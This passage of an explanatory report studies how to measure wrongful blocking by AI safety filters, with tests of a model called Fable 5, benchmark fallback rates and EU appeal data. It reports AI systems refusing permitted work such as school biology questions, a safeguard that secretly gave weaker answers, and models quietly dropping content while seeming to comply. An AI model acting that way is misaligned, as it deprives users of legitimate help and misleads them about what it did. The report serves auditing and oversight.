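Partial pooling makes estimates for such groups more stable by pulling them towards an average, with a stronger pull on smaller groups. Suppose a community has 4 wrongful blocks among 2,000 allowed answers, a rate of 0.2%. If the provider gives the overall rate of 0.05% as much weight as 10,000 answers, it adds 5 blocks and 10,000 answers to the community's totals. The estimate becomes 9 in 12,000, or 0.075%. With the same weight, a community with 400 blocks among 200,000 answers, also 0.2%, gets an estimate of 0.193%. The provider can choose the weight by estimating how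 much the true rates differ between communities.

Pooling can hide a serious problem in a small group. If the filter wrongly blocks 5% of answers about snake venom, pulling that estimate towards the average for all topics would make the filter look much better than it is. Herlihy and colleagues reduce this risk by also drawing on groups that share a characteristic, so the venom estimate could move towards the rate for toxicology instead. In their tests, this was considerably more accurate than treating each group separately, especially for small groups. A provider should still publish the raw counts, so that readers can see how much of an estimate comes from the group itself.

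### A fixed list or a search for the worst

Choosing a fixed list of groups before anyone sees the results prevents a provider from dropping an embarrassing comparison and lets it track the same groups over time. But a filter can perform acceptably for every group on the list and still fail badly for a combination of them. Suppose it wrongly blocks 5% of 1,000 daily answers about toxicology in Portuguese. Those 50 errors would raise biology's rate by only 0.025 percentage points, and they might not noticeably raise the rate for Portuguese. To address this problem, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) defines fairness over a very large number of combinations of characteristics instead of one characteristic at a time.

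*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) describes a scan for subgroups with higher false positive rates than the rest of the population. The group that ranks worst in any search will do so partly by chance, so the provider should measure it again on new data before drawing conclusions. The best plan is probably to publish results for a fixed list of groups, search for others each month, and add those that still have a higher rate in a second sample.

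### Poor ranking or a badly placed threshold

Once a provider has found an affected group, it needs to know whether a different threshold would help. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents measures that help answer this. They are based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

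| Measure | Harmful texts from | Harmless texts from | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The classifier can't tell them apart within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Everyone else | The group | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC | The group | Everyone else | Missed harm in the group |

On template sentences containing "homosexual", an early version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It usually scored the toxic sentences in this set above the harmless ones, but it also usually scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other groups. A higher threshold for sentences with that word could have prevented most of the errors. When the subgroup AUC is low, no threshold works well, and the provider needs a better classifier.

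A later version raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91, but Borkan and colleagues found more bias in real comments than in templates. In short comments about gay and lesbian people, the early version's scores for harmless and toxic text overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them well. On the templates, changing the threshold had seemed to be enough.

These measures replaced pinned AUC, an earlier measure from some of the same researchers. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) explains that it fails when some groups have a larger share of toxic text than others. Such differences are common. In the dataset that Borkan and colleagues released, 28% of comments about gay and lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% overall. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an audit of commercial moderation services, still reported its group results with pinned AUC, so its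 comparisons deserve some caution.

AUC averages over all thresholds, which is a drawback for a filter that blocks very little. Suppose 1.5% of harmless biology drafts score higher than every prohibited draft, and the rest score lower than all of them. The BPSN AUC would be 0.985, which looks excellent, but a filter that caught any prohibited drafts would wrongly block at least 1.5% of the harmless biology drafts. The provider should use AUC to diagnose the cause of wrongful blocking and measure the damage with the false positive rate at the actual threshold.

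### Whether error rates should be equal

A filter can apply the same standard to every group and still produce very different false positive rates, so a difference in rates doesn't necessarily mean the filter is unfair. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives an example in which 90% of professional thieves reoffend, compared with 10% of amateurs. One group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A rule that labels every professional high-risk wrongly labels 10 of the 19 people in the first group who don't reoffend, or 53%. In the second group, it wrongly labels 1 of 91, or about 1%.

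Biology resembles the first group because more of its harmless drafts look dangerous. A dangerous answer that the filter misses can also do more harm in biology, which justifies a lower threshold for blocking. Equalizing the rates would mean letting through more dangerous biology drafts or blocking more drafts on other topics. Raising the rate for other topics to 1.5% would add 145,000 wrongful blocks a day without helping biologists. Equal error rates are therefore a poor goal for topics with different risks.

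Equal rates of wrongful blocking are a much better goal for communities asking about the same topic. Instructions for making a toxin are equally dangerous in English and Portuguese, so if the filter blocks allowed toxicology answers twice as often in Portuguese, the provider should assume something is wrong until it finds a good explanation. Portuguese speakers may, for example, ask more advanced questions. To check, reviewers could label drafts in both languages that scored just above the threshold. If 1 in 50 of the English drafts is prohibited but only 1 in 500 of the Portuguese ones, the filter is blocking Portuguese drafts on much weaker evidence.

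Lum and colleagues stress that measurements can't determine which disparities are acceptable. On the invented service, biologists lose 3,000 legitimate answers a day, even if the gap reflects real differences in risk. Eliminating wrongful blocks in biology would reduce the service's total by 60%, so biology is the first place to try a better classifier or verified access.

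## What outsiders can measure, and what providers disclose

Only a provider can make the comparisons in the previous section, because only the provider has the blocked drafts and the traffic they came from. Outsiders can send test questions, log the refusals and study users' complaints. These methods work only if people can tell that a safeguard has acted, and for about two days in June 2026 one of Fable 5's safeguards acted without any visible sign.

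### Blocks that users can't see

At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard against requests that could help rivals build frontier language models, such as requests for help designing AI chips or the systems that train models. Anthropic wrote in the original system card that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, instead of handing them to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune.

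According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried about the effect on academic research and objected most to the secrecy. Anthropic soon changed the policy and apologized, telling Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The system card's changelog for June 11 records that the safeguard now falls back to an Opus model, as the others do.

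A hidden limit is worse for users than an open block because they may rely on the poor answer. It is also very hard to measure, whereas an open block is visible on the first attempt. Suppose a hidden safeguard lowers a model's success rate on some kind of task from 60% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a researcher would have to run about 390 tasks with the safeguard and another 390 without it. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they have no version without the safeguard.

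### What a refusal code reveals

In June, Bricken and colleagues listed three codes that tell developers which policy area led to a block: cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. By November, Anthropic had added one for frontier AI development and one for other harms. A tester can therefore count the blocks in each area, except for the few that come without a code.

A tester who counts handover markers can undercount the answers that came from the weaker fallback model. Once a conversation has switched to that model, its later answers don't carry the marker, although the usage record still shows which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code logged each switch separately from the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

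A tester can avoid most of these problems by leaving fallback off and starting a new conversation for each question, so that every block comes back as a refusal.

### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test of this kind from June 2026. The testers chose eight MMLU subjects: three that should raise no concern (band A), three ordinary courses close to biology and chemistry (band B), and two that they expected the filters to target (band C). They sent the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each subject, each in a separate Claude Code session, and asked for only the letter of the answer.

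| Band | Subject | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | School mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |
| B | School biology | 15 of 15 | 80–100% |
| B | College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% |
| B | College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
| C | Virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
| C | Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–20% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the control model, answered all 120 questions, so it is very unlikely that the questions or a technical fault caused Fable 5's refusals.

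The intervals use Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. If a filter blocks a share p of n questions, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 15 blocks out of 15, the lower end of Wilson's interval simplifies to 15/(15 + 1.96²), or 80%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 100% with no margin of error, but 15 questions are too few to justify that certainty. Even Wilson's intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty here, because they assume a random sample and the testers took the first questions in each file.

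There is only weak evidence for the testers' most striking finding, that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology. If the true rates were the same, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 10% of the time. The evidence that the filters blocked most school biology questions is much stronger, since even the low end of the interval for that rate is 80%.

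The testers found that Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 questions, or 36%, but that rate depends on which subjects they chose. Without the three subjects in band A, it would have been 57% (43 of 75). With eight more subjects that, like philosophy, had no blocks, it would have been 18% (43 of 240). Among the four subjects with any blocks, the rate was 72%. If such questions made up 3% of a service's traffic and the filters blocked nothing else, the overall rate would be 2.2%.

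Bricken and colleagues explain that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with fallback on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity, so the filters were probably working as intended when they produced what the testers describe as a misfire. The blocked questions about giraffes and natural selection are still false positives, but they don't show that the classifier misidentified their topic. Given how broad the filters were, it is surprising that they blocked no computer security questions. The testers suggest that the cybersecurity classifier may react to code and practical operations more than to concepts.

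The test also provides very little evidence about output filters. It measures everything that can stop an answer, including the input filter and refusals by Fable 5 itself. The visible answer would have been a single letter, which leaves an output filter almost nothing to flag. The questions therefore probably caused most of the blocks, although a filter could also have flagged the model's reasoning before the answer. Testing the output filter would have required harmless questions that lead to long answers on sensitive subjects.

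A larger test would be more precise. With 100 random questions per subject, a blocking rate of 73% would have an interval from 64% to 81%. But outside testing works well only for filters that block a lot. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless questions, a tester has to send about 6,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one block.

### Fallback rates in commercial evaluations

Companies whose business is comparing models encountered the same filters while testing other things. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and found that science questions triggered most of the switches. Artificial Analysis also ran GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office and professional work. The September results come from Artificial Analysis and from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

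| Model | Test | Handled by a fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Intelligence Index (10 tests combined) | about 8% of tasks |
| Fable 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of tasks |
| Fable 5 | GDPval-AA | 2% of tasks |
| Fable 5.1 | Intelligence Index | about 4% of output tokens |
| Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 tasks (9%) |
| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | 195 of 262 tasks (74%) |

The Intelligence Index figure of 8% is a share of tasks and the later figure of 4% is a share of tokens, so the drop doesn't show that the filters improved. Suppose that in June fallback handled 80 of 1,000 tasks, all science questions with 1,000-token answers, and the other 920 answers averaged 10,000 tokens. Fallback would then have served 8% of tasks but only 0.9% of tokens, so a later figure of 4% of tokens could mean that fallback had become more common.

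The word "refused" causes a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, but the pass rates in the same article imply 15%. The figures may differ because one includes tasks in which the model switched partway through and the other omits some of them.

In June, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) described frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions, which mainly affected four of its tests. For Fable 5.1, Vals AI published scores both with fallback to weaker models and with every fallback counted as a failure. Two scores are more useful than one because the difference shows how much the weaker models contributed. On Terminal-Bench, the score fell from 85.0% to 79.0%, so the fallback models must have completed about 16 of the 23 tasks diverted to them. On SRE Bench, it fell from 22.9% to 10.7%. Fable 5.1 therefore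 completed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), while the fallback models completed 32 of the 195 diverted tasks (16%). Some of that gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on biology tasks 10,552 times. In one drug-development test, the model answered 7 of 100 tasks. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, but it refused to interpret how human genetic variants affect responses to drugs. These results are consistent with Anthropic's advice not to use the model for professional biology.

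The results also depended heavily on the harness, the program that passes tasks to the model and lets it use tools. On one set of tasks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with a harness called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. An outsider who tests a filter through only one harness may therefore get a refusal rate that doesn't apply to people who use another.

LatchBio used the timing of refusals to work out which stage caused them. On its biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests the input filter caused them. On its other tests, most came after the model had started work, typically after about 1,900 output tokens and four commands. These later refusals don't prove that an output filter was responsible, because in 40% of these cases the model had opened a file of biological data, whose contents became new input for the filters to check.

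### Filters that change over time

Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Fable models four times between July and November 2026, so test results from June no longer describe them. To notice unannounced changes, someone has to repeat the same test regularly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this.

One monitoring system uses fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. It asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page every two weeks, and sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation service every week. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The moderation service flagged 2.4%.

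Only the last figure clearly measures a separate filter. The others mostly reflect the models' own refusals, although DeepSeek and GPT-5 sometimes returned an error code instead of an answer, which suggests a filter outside the model. Nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the page's length as a reason, though it repeated hundreds of longer pages.

Violence accounted for 81.5% of the moderation service's flags. The flagged pages included an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter and an article on human rights in Turkmenistan. OpenAI's policy distinguishes extremely graphic violence from neutral descriptions, so many of these flags were probably false positives.

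The models' behaviour changed in ways that OpenAI had not announced. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, a difference of roughly four pages, since each topic had about ten. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages on abortion to refusing two (20%). Dai and colleagues note that Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but they have no evidence of a connection.

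A model can give different responses to the same request, so Dai and colleagues repeated some of the GPT-4.1 tests 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular checks had recorded no refusals for that page.

The last result shows why single runs are risky. If a model always has a 75% chance of refusing a page, two single runs will disagree 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), so the model's treatment of the page will often seem to have changed when it hasn't. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase. That seems reasonable because several pages changed at about the same time, but there was no earlier set of 100 runs to compare with. Anyone who monitors a filter should run borderline items many times from the start.

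A falling refusal rate can also mislead if the model withholds content without any notice. Dai and colleagues found that newer models such as GPT-5 sometimes replaced or removed parts of a page while seeming to comply, and the researchers left these responses out of the refusal rates. Their method is well suited to detecting these changes because the tester already knows what the complete answer should be.

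### What appeals can and can't show

Appeals offer some evidence of what happens to real users, which test questions don't show. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decisions, first through the platform and then through an independent dispute body. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the Act took effect.

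That is roughly 50 million reversals. The 30% isn't an error rate for all decisions, because appeals aren't a random sample. The number of reversals works better as a rough minimum for mistakes, since people may ignore minor ones or never learn that a platform made a decision.

The dispute bodies see a much smaller and less typical selection. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which just over 3,300 were within its scope. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reports that the centre overturned more than three quarters of the 1,500 decisions it ruled on.

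Not all of these rulings mean that the platform made a mistake. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* explains that the centre often ruled for the user when a platform supplied no details. Suppose the centre received no content in 600 of 1,500 cases and ruled for the user in all 600, and overturned 540 of the other 900 after examining the content. It would have overturned 76% of all the decisions, but only 60% of those it could examine. Missing evidence can also leave a dispute undecided. The centre received no content from YouTube and decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it.

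Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and overturned 70% of 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech (Euronews, 2026). In the overturned cases, the centre thought the platform had removed too little, so combining them with wrongful removals would produce an overturn rate that measures neither problem. The centre also says that platforms still don't provide the content it needs to independently review most disputes over suspended accounts.

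Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee a remedy either. RTÉ reports that the centre's decisions aren't binding, and that Meta carried out about half of the ones it responded to, around 100 cases. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that a similar body found for the user in 59% of cases. Another calculated that TikTok ended up handling the content as the body had recommended in close to 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

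Chatbot users have no comparable independent body to appeal to. Appeals Centre Europe covers six services, all social media platforms, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic invites users to report wrongful blocks with a feedback button and uses the reports to improve its safeguards, but its help page describes no procedure for ruling on an individual block. An independent body would also need access to the suppressed draft. The centre accepts disputes about content removed in the past six months, but the retention period for Fable 5 is 30 days, so a provider would have to keep disputed drafts for longer.

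### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

The Act also requires companies to publish information about mistakes that nobody appeals. Under Article 15, all but the smallest online intermediaries that moderate content automatically must report indicators of their systems' accuracy and "possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language.

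The Act doesn't define an error rate, so two companies could count different things. Wei and colleagues wrote their sampling method partly to fill this gap. The breakdown covers only official EU languages, so it could show that a filter makes more mistakes in Maltese than in German, but not a difference between Arabic and Hebrew like the one BSR found at Meta. It also doesn't have to show error rates for topics such as medicine. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms and conditions, according to the European Commission. An error rate measured against those terms won't include legitimate content that the terms prohibit.

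On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which subjects it to stricter rules under the Act. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that this was a first for an AI chatbot. ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that a service should count as a search engine even if it writes its own answers instead of listing links. The law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance.

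It is uncertain whether OpenAI will then have to report the error rate of its output filters. The Act defines content moderation as action against illegal or prohibited information "provided by recipients of the service". This plausibly covers input filters, which act on users' requests, but it covers output filters less clearly, because the user didn't provide the model's answer. Regulators or courts could still interpret the definition more broadly. The extra duty to report accuracy by language applies to very large platforms, but ChatGPT is designated as a search engine.

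Other duties may prove more useful. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains that newly designated services must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create. Under the Act, these risks include harm to freedom of expression, which could cover a filter blocking legitimate answers. Vetted researchers can request data from designated services to study such risks. A researcher who obtained a random sample of suppressed drafts could estimate false positives far better than by using test questions.

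### What an audit report should state

A provider doesn't have to wait for the law to settle these questions. Its audit report should state:

- the dates, products and filter versions that the audit covers, and every change to the filters during that time
- everything the safeguards can do to an answer, including actions that users don't see and later requests that go straight to a fallback model
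- the written policy that reviewers applied, and whether the provider counts blocks inside its safety margin as false positives
- how many blocks came from the input filter, from the output filter before the user saw any text, and from the output filter partway through an answer, with the model's own refusals listed separately
- the number of wrongful blocks as well as the rate, with the total number of exchanges, sessions and users, and how many sessions had more than one block
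- how many blocked drafts reviewers read, how they chose them, whether they knew the filter's decision, and how often they disagreed
- the error rates of any language model that helped with the labelling, measured on drafts from the same filter
- separate estimates for misreadings, for the safety margin, and for legitimate work that the policy prohibits
- results by topic and language, and by community where the provider can measure it, with raw counts and confidence intervals
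- how much prohibited content the same filters missed in the same period, or the best available evidence if the provider can't estimate it
- how many users reported a wrongful block, how many reports staff reviewed, how many they upheld, and how many they couldn't check because the draft was gone
- which traffic the audit left out, such as that of customers whose text the provider may not read
- the results of a fixed public set of harmless questions, each run many times, so that outsiders can repeat the test and see when the filters change
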